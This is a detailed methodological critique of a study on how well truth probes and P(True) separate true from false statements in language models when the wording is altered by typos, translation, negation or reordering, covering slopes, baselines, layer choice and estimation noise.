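The slope also depends on the AUROC for the original sentences. Llama 3.2 1B started at 0.59 on the True-False dataset, so its AUROC could fall by only 0.09 before reaching chance. Haller and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of model sizes because its flat slope would look like robustness. Translation lowers the AUROC without raising perplexity, so a line based on perplexity can't describe its effect.

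One of their checks needs correcting. To confirm that the choice of measure doesn't matter, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis for OLMo-7B-Instruct with 6-gram scores in place of perplexity. These slopes are positive because a higher score means more familiar text. The perplexity slopes that they set beside them match those of another model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | 6-gram slope, OLMo | Perplexity slope used for comparison | OLMo's own perplexity slope |
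|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.91 | −0.46 | −1.37 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the decline is more pronounced with 6-gram scores. Their comparison supports this only for the nonlinear probe, and OLMo's actual perplexity slopes are steeper than its 6-gram slopes for both methods. Unless the slopes really are standardised, the two kinds also have different units, so comparing their sizes is not very informative. The main point still holds for OLMo, because separability falls as text becomes less familiar by either measure.

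### Does the meaning survive?

All of this assumes that an altered statement still makes the same claim, but a random typo can change the claim. Changing one letter turns "The city of Tehran is in Iran" into "The city of Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but keeps its "true" label. Such changes are presumably rare, and a more common problem is probably a name that no longer identifies anything. Most readers can tell that "Pariw" means Paris, but a misspelled village name may be as unrecognisable as an invented one like Norminsk, leaving no fact to test.

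Human checks suggest that frequent typos often change what a text says. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) reports that misspelled prompts kept their content in 88.3% of cases at a typo rate of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. The prompts were chatbot instructions, so the percentages may not hold for statements about cities. Still, five edits to the 31-character Paris sentence would alter about one character in six.

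Typos that destroy a statement's meaning lower the AUROC however good the model is. Suppose that 12% of the statements became undecidable, and that a probe scored half of these like true statements and half like false ones. Even if the probe were perfect on the rest, its AUROC could not exceed 0.94. With 37% undecidable, the limit would be about 0.82. This could explain a moderate loss under heavy typos, but not a fall to chance. Results with the lightest typos are better evidence about the model, because more of the statements keep their meaning.

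*Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing models' sensitivity to prompt wording, also uses AugLy but treats typos as one of its four riskiest word-level changes. It counts the meaning as preserved if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Human and model judges check this. Haller and colleagues describe no comparable check, though checking a few hundred of their altered statements would have resolved much of the doubt.

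Machine translation makes mistakes too. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmark questions that DeepL translated into other European languages. In a French version of MMLU, the moral verdict "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. A Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to find errors, and it marked at least one in 63% of the translated cases, though these errors include clumsy style as well as changed meaning. Models were 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when GPT-5.2 had marked an error, even after controlling for whether they could solve the English original.

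NLLB-200 and DeepL may differ in how many errors they make. Short sentences about cities are easy to translate correctly, so translation probably introduces the fewest errors in True-False and the most in the long questions in MMLU.

Negation has similar problems in practice. Haller and colleagues generated their negated sentences with Negate, a program that applies grammatical rules and, according to its documentation, has "no notion of meaning". It turns "There are some features to be implemented" into "There aren't some features to be implemented", which could also mean there are a lot of them. The program should make few mistakes on simple sentences like the one about Paris.

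Punctuation noise and Yoda word order are much less open to this objection. Punctuation noise leaves the letters and their order unchanged, and Yoda word order only reorders the words, so a patient reader can recover the original statement from either. If separability falls under these two changes, lost meaning is an unlikely explanation.

An even cleaner change would be to keep the text the same but split it into different tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes this method, which might give a model "Fr" and "ance" instead of "France". The meaning stays the same because the characters do, but the token sequence would rarely have appeared in training. The study applies the method to benchmark questions and uses typos for comparison. It would also suit truth probes well.

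However, users are unlikely to send retokenised text, and Haller and colleagues concede that the same is true of punctuation noise. They use the noise to push statements away from the training data, not to imitate real use. They would have preferred to rephrase statements in natural but less common language, but found this hard to automate without changing the meaning.

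## How much separability is lost, and for which probes, models and subjects?

Haller and colleagues found that separability fell as statements became less familiar, with all three probing methods, on all four datasets and in at least eight of the ten models they tested. The size of the fall is harder to establish, because they summarise it as the slope of AUROC against perplexity, and some of the largest differences between models and between subjects are partly due to properties of that slope.

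The published slopes are probably in percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. If so, a slope of −0.5 means AUROC falls by 0.05 when average perplexity rises by 10.

### Three methods on one model

On the original True-False statements, the linear probe, the nonlinear probe and P(True) all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. P(True) had a slope of −0.64, and the two activation probes had slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. Haller and colleagues attribute the −0.43 slope to the linear probe in their main text but to the nonlinear probe in their appendix. The inconsistency makes little difference because the two slopes differ by less than their standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

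At these slopes, a rise of 20 in perplexity lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to about 0.87 for the activation probes and 0.83 for P(True). The fitted lines would reach chance only after perplexity rose by about 100 for the activation probes and 72 for P(True). Haller and colleagues write that the representations "collapse", but this decline is more gradual than that word suggests.

The robustness of P(True) relative to the other methods varies by model, although it looks like the least robust method here. Excluding the two Gemma models, whose results have their own problems, P(True) had the steepest True-False slope in four models and the flattest in the other four. In two of the models where it was steepest, the margin was only 0.01.

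The nonlinear probe held up no better against typos than the linear one. Its slope was about the same as the linear probe's in Llama 3.1 8B and much steeper in some other models, such as the base version of OLMo 7B (−1.45 against −0.79). If typos had merely bent the boundary between true and false statements, the nonlinear probe should have done better.

A nonlinear probe has little advantage on unaltered text either. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly identical AUROC curves across layers for linear probes and small neural networks, in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was more accurate than a neural network at classifying statements. A network with a million parameters is probably harder to fit to a few thousand examples. Haller and colleagues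 trained their network for only five passes through the data and used no weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting. A better-tuned network might recover some of the separability that theirs lost.

### Simple statements and exam questions

For Llama 3.1 8B, the slopes on the four datasets were:

| Dataset | Linear | Nonlinear | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
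| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The nonlinear probe's AUROC started between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. The slope is steepest on MMLU with every method, and for the nonlinear probe it is about four times as steep there as on True-False.

That gap depends heavily on which MMLU exam topics are included. Haller and colleagues used only 11 of the 57 to save computing time. Three of those 11 are history topics whose questions average more than 200 words, while only five of all 57 topics average more than 100. They also fitted a separate probe to each topic, and the slopes averaged −1.06 over the 11 topics and −0.79 over all 57.

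The paper also reports a slope of only −0.53 for the same model and the nonlinear probe on what it calls the full MMLU dataset. The P(True) slope likewise shrinks, from −1.95 to −0.59. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If "full" means all 57 topics, the choice of topics changes the slope by a factor of more than three, and MMLU is hardly more fragile than True-False.

### Typos, translation and negation

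For Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False dataset, typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order all lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. We would expect this pattern if unfamiliar wording caused the loss. Lost meaning could produce much the same pattern with typos, but it is unlikely to explain the Yoda result.

Translation broke this pattern by lowering AUROC while hardly changing perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two activation probes, but it clearly lowered the AUROC of P(True). Haller and colleagues interpret the probes' unchanged AUROC as evidence that the representations are robust to negation. But a refitted probe can learn that the labels have swapped, so the drop in P(True)'s AUROC is better evidence of how well the model itself judges negated sentences.

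A later study, *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller loss from translation. It used 1,500 claims, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming", in English and seven other languages. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each language on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. Averaged over eight models, the AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages.

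| Model | English | Other languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.923 | 0.893 | 0.030 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.013 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.928 | 0.911 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.942 | 0.891 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.013 |

Ahmad and colleagues report the best layer for each language, which probably helps explain the smaller loss. Unlike Haller and colleagues, they would still pick up a truth signal that translation had moved to another layer.

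Ahmad and colleagues also read the activation at a different position. They asked the model whether each claim was true and read the activation just before it answered. By then the model may already have worked out a verdict, which should be easier for a probe to detect than whatever the model computes when it only reads a statement. Their claims are also very uniform, since all come from 18 templates and two thirds concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

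Translation lowered AUROC more for the models' own answers than for the probes. When Ahmad and colleagues scored claims by how much more likely a model was to answer TRUE than FALSE, the average AUROC fell from 0.870 in English to 0.823 in the other languages. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the model's answers scored 0.523, close to chance, while a linear probe scored 0.871. A drop in an output-based score such as P(True) can therefore greatly overstate how much information the activations have lost.

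### Ten models

The next table gives some of the slopes Haller and colleagues measured for each model. All the models except the base version of OLMo 7B are instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests).

| Model | Linear, True-False | Nonlinear, True-False | P(True), True-False | Nonlinear, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
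| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 |

For the eight Llama and OLMo models, the three methods and four datasets give 96 slopes, 95 of them negative. The exception is P(True) for the base OLMo 7B on TruthfulQA, with a slope of 0.13 and an equally large standard error. The 96 results aren't independent, since the models were all tested on the same altered texts, but the direction of the effect is very consistent.

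The sizes of the slopes are much less consistent. OLMo 7B has one of the steepest nonlinear slopes on True-False and one of the flattest on MMLU. This older model could probably answer few MMLU questions correctly, so it had little separability to lose. The same floor effect would explain the base version's nearly flat P(True) slope. A base model isn't trained to answer questions about whether a statement is true, so P(True) may have started close to chance. The activation probes have similar slopes in the base and instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that instruction tuning changed the activations less than the answers.

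### Are the Gemma models robust?

Haller and colleagues name Gemma 3 4B as the most robust model because its nonlinear True-False slope is −0.07. This is hard to accept given the linear results, where Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. Gemma 3 12B has the same result on three of them.

A standard error of zero means that the points lie exactly on the fitted line. If the line is also flat, the AUROC was the same for every altered version of the dataset. No working probe would produce this result, because even harmless edits move a few statements up or down the ranking. A probe that gives every statement the same score would produce it, since its AUROC is always 0.5. Perfect separation of every version would also give a flat line, but this is very unlikely on TruthfulQA, where the other methods and models fall well short of perfect separation.

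So the linear probe on Gemma most likely never rose above chance. This is unlikely to be true of Gemma models in general. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports linear directions in Gemma 3 that identify harmful requests with an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward. Ahmad and colleagues trained linear truth probes on two models from the previous generation, Gemma 2, and got AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.928 in English.

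A numerical fault is one possible cause. Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, found that Gemma 3's activations become infinite in float16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Haller and colleagues ran their experiments on V100 graphics cards, which are prone to this problem because their fast matrix hardware supports no other 16-bit format. They don't state which format they used for Gemma, so this explanation is a guess. Very large but finite activations could also be the cause. Their published probe code doesn't rescale its inputs, and large inputs push the sigmoid's output to exactly 0 or 1, so many statements get the same score.

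The nonlinear probe and P(True) did produce varying scores for Gemma, but their slopes are mostly small compared with their standard errors. On MMLU, for example, the nonlinear probe's slope for Gemma 3 12B is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.68. If overflow also distorted the model's predictions, the perplexities would be unreliable too. The Gemma results are best set aside until someone repeats the experiments with a linear probe that works on the original statements.

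### Is the largest model the most fragile?

Llama 3.1 70B has the steepest slopes of all ten models on all four datasets, with both the linear and the nonlinear probe. With the nonlinear probe, its slope is −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU, compared with −0.43 and −1.76 for the 8B model. Haller and colleagues suggest that greater scale may make representations less robust.

The trend across model sizes is less regular when Llama 3.2 1B is included. That model was excluded because its starting AUROC of 0.59 should make its slope flat, but only its P(True) slope is flat, at −0.12. Its nonlinear slope on True-False is −0.71, steeper than for the 3B and 8B models. From 0.59, a line that steep would reach chance after a rise of only 13 units of perplexity, so 0.59 is probably the starting value for P(True) alone. From the smallest model to the largest, the nonlinear slopes are −0.71, −0.45,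 −0.43 and −1.53, so only the 70B model supports a trend toward steeper slopes in larger models.

One reason for doubt is that a larger model's perplexities probably cover a narrower range, which steepens the slope. The MMLU slope of −5.30 is a sign of this, because at that rate separation would drop from perfect to chance if perplexity rose by only 9.4 units. The altered datasets must therefore lie close together on the perplexity scale.

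A narrow perplexity range can't be the full explanation, though, because P(True) uses the same perplexities as the probes, so a narrow range steepens all their slopes in a given model by the same factor. The ratio of two slopes from the same model is therefore just the ratio of the AUROC losses. On True-False, the nonlinear probe loses 0.63 times as much AUROC as P(True) in the 3B model, 0.67 times as much in the 8B model and 4.1 times as much in the 70B model.

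In the 70B model, the activation probe lost far more separability than P(True). Perplexity alone could explain the steep slope only if the 70B model's perplexities covered a range 3.6 times narrower than the 8B model's. The 70B model's P(True) slope of −0.37 would then be about −0.10 on the 8B model's scale, six times flatter than the 8B model's −0.64. A better model may be more robust in its answers, but an improvement that large seems unlikely.

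The choice of layers is another possible explanation. In every model but the smallest, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth layer from the end and the last layer. These cover the upper half of the 32-layer 8B model fairly well. But the 70B model has 80 layers, and they tested none between layer 28 and roughly layer 72. A probe on one of the six layers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the original statements, but that layer may not have been a good one for the altered statements.

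Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of layers matters. Their probes separated true from false translated claims with an AUROC of 0.76 in the lowest 30% of layers and about 0.90 in higher layers. Three of the six layers tested in the 70B model fall in that lowest 30%. Ahmad and colleagues searched every third layer across most of the depth of a different 70B model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found a loss from translation of only 0.013, compared with 0.030 in Llama 3.2 3B. These results cover only one other 70B model and one kind of change, but they give no sign that truth is harder to read in larger models.

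The 70B model's activations also have 8,192 numbers each, twice as many as the 8B model's, so a probe on the larger model has about twice as many weights to fit from the same statements. On clean text, the activations for true and false statements may differ enough that this doesn't matter. Once typos shrink that difference, the larger probe may overfit sooner. Repeating the test with probes on the middle layers and stronger regularisation would show how much of the 70B model's apparent fragility remains.

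### World history and sociology

Haller and colleagues also compared MMLU topics, using the nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. High-school world history and sociology start with similar AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.80, but the slope is −2.04 for world history and −0.57 for sociology. They infer that the model has learned some subjects more robustly than others.

The questions also differ in length. World history questions, which often quote a passage from a historical source, average 238 words, while sociology questions average 22. Five MMLU topics average more than 100 words: the three high-school histories (world, European and US), professional law and professional medicine. These five have the steepest slopes of all 57 topics. Haller and colleagues see no clear overall association between length and robustness, but note that the topics with particularly long questions lose separability faster.

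Starting perplexity also distorts the comparison. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so an edit that adds a fixed amount of surprise multiplies the perplexity. Adding 0.5, for example, multiplies it by 1.65, so a topic that starts at 10 rises by 6.5 units and one that starts at 16 rises by 10.4. If both lose 0.065 of AUROC (6.5 points), their slopes are −1.0 and −0.63 points per unit of perplexity. The topic that started out more predictable looks more fragile, although both lost the same amount.

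The topic figures fit this account well. Across the fifteen topics with questions averaging under 35 words and a starting AUROC of at least 0.80, the correlation between slope and starting perplexity is 0.89, so topics with lower perplexity tend to decline more steeply. High-school biology, for instance, has a perplexity of 9.4 and a slope of −1.16, while business ethics has a perplexity of 17.1 and a slope of −0.65.

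Multiplying a topic's slope by its starting perplexity removes most of this effect. The product is the number of AUROC points the fitted line loses when perplexity doubles from its starting value. It is 10.8 for high-school biology and 11.1 for business ethics, so their apparent difference in robustness almost disappears.

### Topics with little to lose

Topics that start near chance have little separability to lose, which must explain some of their flatter slopes. The eight topics with a starting AUROC of 0.61 or below have an average slope of −0.39, compared with −0.84 for the 15 short topics that start at 0.80 or above. Virology has the flattest slope of any topic, −0.05, but its starting AUROC is only 0.59.

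Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general remedy, which is to place every probe score between a floor and a ceiling:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple inputs alone allow, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. Garg tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. For these, the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The probe score was R², the share of variation that the probe explains. When the simulated studies became noisier, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the fall in R² does not show that the representation got worse.

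For truth probes, chance (an AUROC of 0.5) can serve as a rough floor, and perfect separation as the ceiling for the original statements. The next table applies both corrections to eight topics. Its last column divides the points lost per doubling of perplexity by the starting AUROC minus 0.5.

| Topic | Words | Starting AUROC | Perplexity | Slope | Points lost per doubling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
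| World history | 238 | 0.83 | 8.5 | −2.04 | 17.3 | 53% |
| US history | 215 | 0.81 | 6.3 | −1.80 | 11.4 | 37% |
| Professional medicine | 111 | 0.77 | 5.0 | −2.25 | 11.2 | 42% |
| Anatomy | 20 | 0.84 | 10.1 | −1.01 | 10.2 | 30% |
| Marketing | 27 | 0.91 | 15.4 | −0.79 | 12.2 | 30% |
| Sociology | 22 | 0.80 | 16.0 | −0.57 | 9.1 | 30% |
| Electrical engineering | 19 | 0.64 | 19.3 | −0.20 | 3.9 | 28% |
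| Virology | 22 | 0.59 | 15.2 | −0.05 | 0.8 | 8% |

Most of the variation between subjects disappears when the loss is measured as a share of headroom. The slope for US history is nine times as steep as the one for electrical engineering, but the shares lost are 37% and 28%. Anatomy, marketing and sociology lose similar shares. World history still loses more than the subjects with short texts, and European history is close behind it at 51%. Length may be the reason, since a probe on the final token depends on what the model has carried forward from a long, damaged passage.

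The corrected figures are approximate. Haller and colleagues give no standard errors for individual topics, and dividing by a small headroom magnifies any error. Virology's 8% is therefore very weak evidence of how robustly the model has learned virology. A straight line may also poorly predict what happens when perplexity doubles.

The ceiling can fall too, as it did in Garg's simulations. The best possible probe would give undecidable statements a middle score, so it would rank a pair at random only when both statements were undecidable. Its AUROC would be about 0.99 with 12% of the statements undecidable and about 0.94 with 35%. Suppose that heavy typos lower the ceiling from 1.00 to 0.94 and that the measured AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.90. Relative to chance (0.50), the probe achieved 0.46 of a possible 0.50, or 92%, before the typos and 0.40 of a possible 0.44, or 91%, after them. Nearly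 all of the loss would then come from the text rather than the activations.

### Does more training data help?

Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how well the training data covers a subject, and observe that familiar topics aren't more robust than unfamiliar ones. For example, separability falls sharply for US history, which has low perplexity, but hardly falls for electrical engineering, which has high perplexity. They suggest that larger training sets may not be enough to give models robust knowledge.

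The corrected figures remove most of the support for this. Electrical engineering starts at 0.64, so it has little separability to lose, and its high perplexity flattens the slope further. US history starts higher and has much lower perplexity. The way the slope scales with perplexity would produce the correlation of 0.89 among the short topics even if all the topics were equally robust, so the correlation does not show that better coverage makes knowledge more fragile.

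Perplexity is also a poor measure of how often the training data covers a subject's facts. A long historical passage has low perplexity partly because each sentence helps the model predict the next, whether or not the model can answer the question that follows. A fairer test would count how often the training data states each fact and in how many wordings, then compare well-covered facts with rare ones in questions of the same length. This would be possible with the OLMo models because their training corpus is public.

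### Questions the model answers correctly

AUROC on exam questions may be low because the model doesn't know the answers. To check whether this explains the decline, Haller and colleagues measured separability on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the usual multiple-choice format.

The AUROC was higher on the correctly answered questions, as expected, but it fell at least as quickly as on the full set. The nonlinear probe's slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.53 on the full set. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. So the decline also affects questions that the model answers correctly in the standard format, and the model may fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to these questions after the wording changes.

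The slightly steeper slopes don't mean that known facts are more fragile. If the full set started at 0.80 and the known-fact subset at 0.88, both would lose about 1.8% of their margin above chance per unit of perplexity.

Some of the decline on the subset may also come from how Haller and colleagues selected it. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will still be right a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% on anatomy. If it knew 57% of the answers and guessed the rest, about one in six of its correct answers was a lucky guess. Such guesses may reflect a slight preference that depends on the original wording, and a few typos could easily reverse it. Selecting questions that the model answers correctly in several wordings would remove many of these guesses.

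## Is the loss in the model's representation or in the probe?

Truth probes score lower on misspelled, reordered and translated statements than on the originals. Haller and colleagues blame the model and call its knowledge brittle. The other possibility is that the activations still carry the information and the probe fails to find it. Their case against that possibility has four steps:

1. They train the probe on altered statements and test it on other statements with the same alteration.
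2. A boundary left over from the original wording therefore can't cause the errors.
3. If the altered statements were as separable as the originals, training would find a new boundary that worked just as well.
4. The new probe scores lower, so the model's activations must separate true from false less well.

Refitting the probe rules out a boundary left over from the original training data, the usual explanation when a classifier fails on unfamiliar data. It is much less safe to assume that training would find a new boundary if one existed. That holds only if the probe reads an activation that contains information about truth and has enough statements to learn from. Even if the activations do separate less well, the average difference between true and false statements may not have shrunk, because extra random variation can make the two groups overlap more.

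### The layer

Haller and colleagues may have overstated the loss because they chose each probe's layer using only the original statements. Suppose that layer 16 scores 0.97 on the originals and 0.85 on misspelled statements, while layer 24 scores 0.96 and 0.92. They would choose layer 16 because it scores 0.01 higher on the originals, and they would report a loss of 0.12. Choosing the best layer for each version would give a loss of 0.05.

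The best layer depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false in plain statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward. Sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became separable only at much later layers, as did statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. They also computed the ratio of the variance between the true and false groups to the variance within them, which earlier researchers had used to choose a layer. This ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks.

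A misspelled sentence plausibly needs extra processing too, since the model has to work out that "Pariw" means Paris before it can check the country. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified the 0.5% of neurons most strongly associated with typos. All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers, but Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. The researchers infer that Gemma 2 repairs typos early and the other two repair them late. If that's right, a probe might be able to read the truth of a misspelled statement in Llama 3 only near the final layers. The evidence is indirect, though, because a neuron that responds to a typo isn't necessarily repairing it.

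On familiar text, probing a poor layer reduces separability fairly little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, which are fluent but false or unsupported. Averaged over three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets, regularised logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers were 12 to 14, just below the lowest layer that Haller and colleagues tried in their version of that model. Lee, Seo and Lim didn't test altered text, where the loss could be larger.

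### The token

All the activation probes in Haller and colleagues' study read the final token. Whether this is a good place to read depends on how far the effect of a typo spreads. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this directly in *Latent Undertow*. They replaced a letter in each of 100 ordinary prompts with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models.

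The activation at the affected token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. For comparison, Llama's activations at the ends of two unrelated prompts differ by about 35 degrees. Within about ten tokens, the effect had dropped below 15% of its original size.

David and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise malicious user requests from one token at the end of the message. Ordinary typing errors lowered its AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the probe caught noticeably fewer malicious requests at a strict limit on false alarms. A small neural network reading the same token lost as much as the linear probe. Retraining the linear probe on text with typing errors recovered about 70% of the loss. Adding a short fixed text after the message and training a probe to read at the end of that text recovered 95%.

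Refitting a probe at the same token can therefore leave a loss that reading a slightly later token removes. In the sentence about Paris, a typo in "Paris" falls four tokens before the full stop, and a typo in "France" falls one token before it. In short statements, the token that truth probes usually read is always close to the typo. Haller and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones, which also fits this explanation, since a more flexible classifier can't correct for a bad reading position.

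The comparison is limited because David and colleagues' probe detected intent, not truth. The intent of a request is usually spread over many words, so a model can recover it without the misspelled one, but the truth of "The city of Pariw is in France" depends on the misspelled word. When the effect of a typo fades, the model may have recognised the word, or the later activations may depend little on it. A truth probe would benefit only if the model had recognised the word.

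If typos lower the AUROC more when they are closer to the final token, a few typos should lower it less in a long passage than in a short sentence. We can't test this with the slopes Haller and colleagues report, because each slope divides the drop in AUROC by the rise in perplexity, which is also smaller in long passages. Plotting AUROC against the distance between the typo and the final token would be a better check.

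### The same gap with more noise

An AUROC can fall without the average difference between true and false statements getting any smaller. Suppose that a probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves with the same spread (standard deviation). Call the distance between their averages the gap. Subtracting a random false statement's score from a random true one's gives a difference that averages the gap and has a spread √2 times as large, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

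AUROC = Φ( gap / (√2 × spread) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When the two class averages are 3 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(2.12), or 0.98. If an alteration doubles the variance but leaves the averages unchanged, the AUROC falls to Φ(1.5), or 0.93.

| Gap | Variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 2.12 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 |
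| 1.5 | 1 | 0.86 |

Doubling the variance lowers the AUROC as much as shrinking the gap by about 30%, and quadrupling it lowers the AUROC as much as halving the gap. Haller and colleagues report the AUROC but not the averages and variances behind it, so a larger variance or a smaller gap could explain their results.

The cause matters because noise can sometimes be averaged out. Suppose the original variance of 1 comes from the statements themselves and typos add another 1, independently at each token. Averaging the scores from four tokens cuts the added variance to 0.25 and raises the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. Averaging would not restore a gap that had shrunk at every token, or remove noise shared by all four tokens, which might occur if the model had mistaken one city for another.

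Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how activations move when a question changes, without using a truth probe. They collected 4,411 facts and mathematical problems and changed the phrasing, format, context or language of each question. For each type of change, they fitted one combination of shift, rotation and rescaling to bring the new activations as close as possible to the originals. On questions left out of the fitting, these transformations accounted for 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared movement.

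Given enough data, a refitted probe can adapt fully to a transformation of this kind, because the activations keep their positions relative to one another. The remaining 4.2% to 6.8% is specific to each question and acts more like noise. Even this small remainder could blur the signal, which is also small. In Lee and colleagues' data, the direction separating factual from hallucinated answers accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, although the two percentages have different bases and can't be compared directly. Shi and colleagues also averaged several versions of each question before measuring, which would have removed some of the noise that a probe sees.

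### Few statements, many dimensions

Even if a good boundary exists, a probe may not have enough data to find it. Lee and colleagues show how much estimation matters on unaltered text. They compared several classifiers at the best layer, with these average AUROCs:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the difference between the averages | 0.499 |
| Only the difference between the averages | 0.834 |
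| Difference corrected for variation, with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, unregularised | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, regularised | 0.952 |

They conclude that the signal is mostly a shift in the average, and the formula above fits that conclusion reasonably well. The gap along the difference between the averages was about 1.5 spreads, for which the formula would give an AUROC of 0.86, close to the measured 0.834.

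The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the difference between the two groups' averages gives any linear score the same average for both groups, so the score will usually end up near chance. The same pattern appears in the earlier example with Paris and Tokyo, where the difference-in-means direction gives an AUROC of 0.75 and what remains after its removal gives 0.5. Logistic regression still reaches 1 by using both parts. The remainder contains no truth signal of its own, but it lets the probe cancel the effect of the subject.

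For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix Σ used in the correction has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate all of them accurately from a few thousand statements. Shrinkage pulls the estimated matrix towards a much simpler one, which reduces the effect of the estimation errors. It closed about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, serves a similar purpose. A small neural network with the same inputs matched regularised logistic regression to within 0.002, so a curved boundary added almost nothing.

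Poor estimation wouldn't matter much here if it lowered the scores for original and altered statements equally, but it usually doesn't. A simplified calculation for the difference-in-means probe shows why. Assume that activations vary equally and independently in all d dimensions, that g is the true gap in spreads, and that the probe learns from n true and n false statements. Errors in the two averages then add useless components to the direction, and the AUROC becomes approximately

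AUROC = Φ( g² / √(2g² + 4d/n) )

With unlimited data, the 4d/n term disappears and this reduces to the earlier formula. The table uses d = 4,096 and the earlier example, in which the alteration doubles the variance.

| Statements of each kind | Original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

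The activations change in the same way in every row, but the measured loss is almost twice as large with 2,500 statements of each kind, roughly the number available from the True-False dataset, as with unlimited data. With 8,192 dimensions, as in the 70B Llama model, and 2,500 statements of each kind, measured separability would fall from 0.95 to 0.83, a loss of 0.12. The extra dimensions alone could therefore make that model look more fragile.

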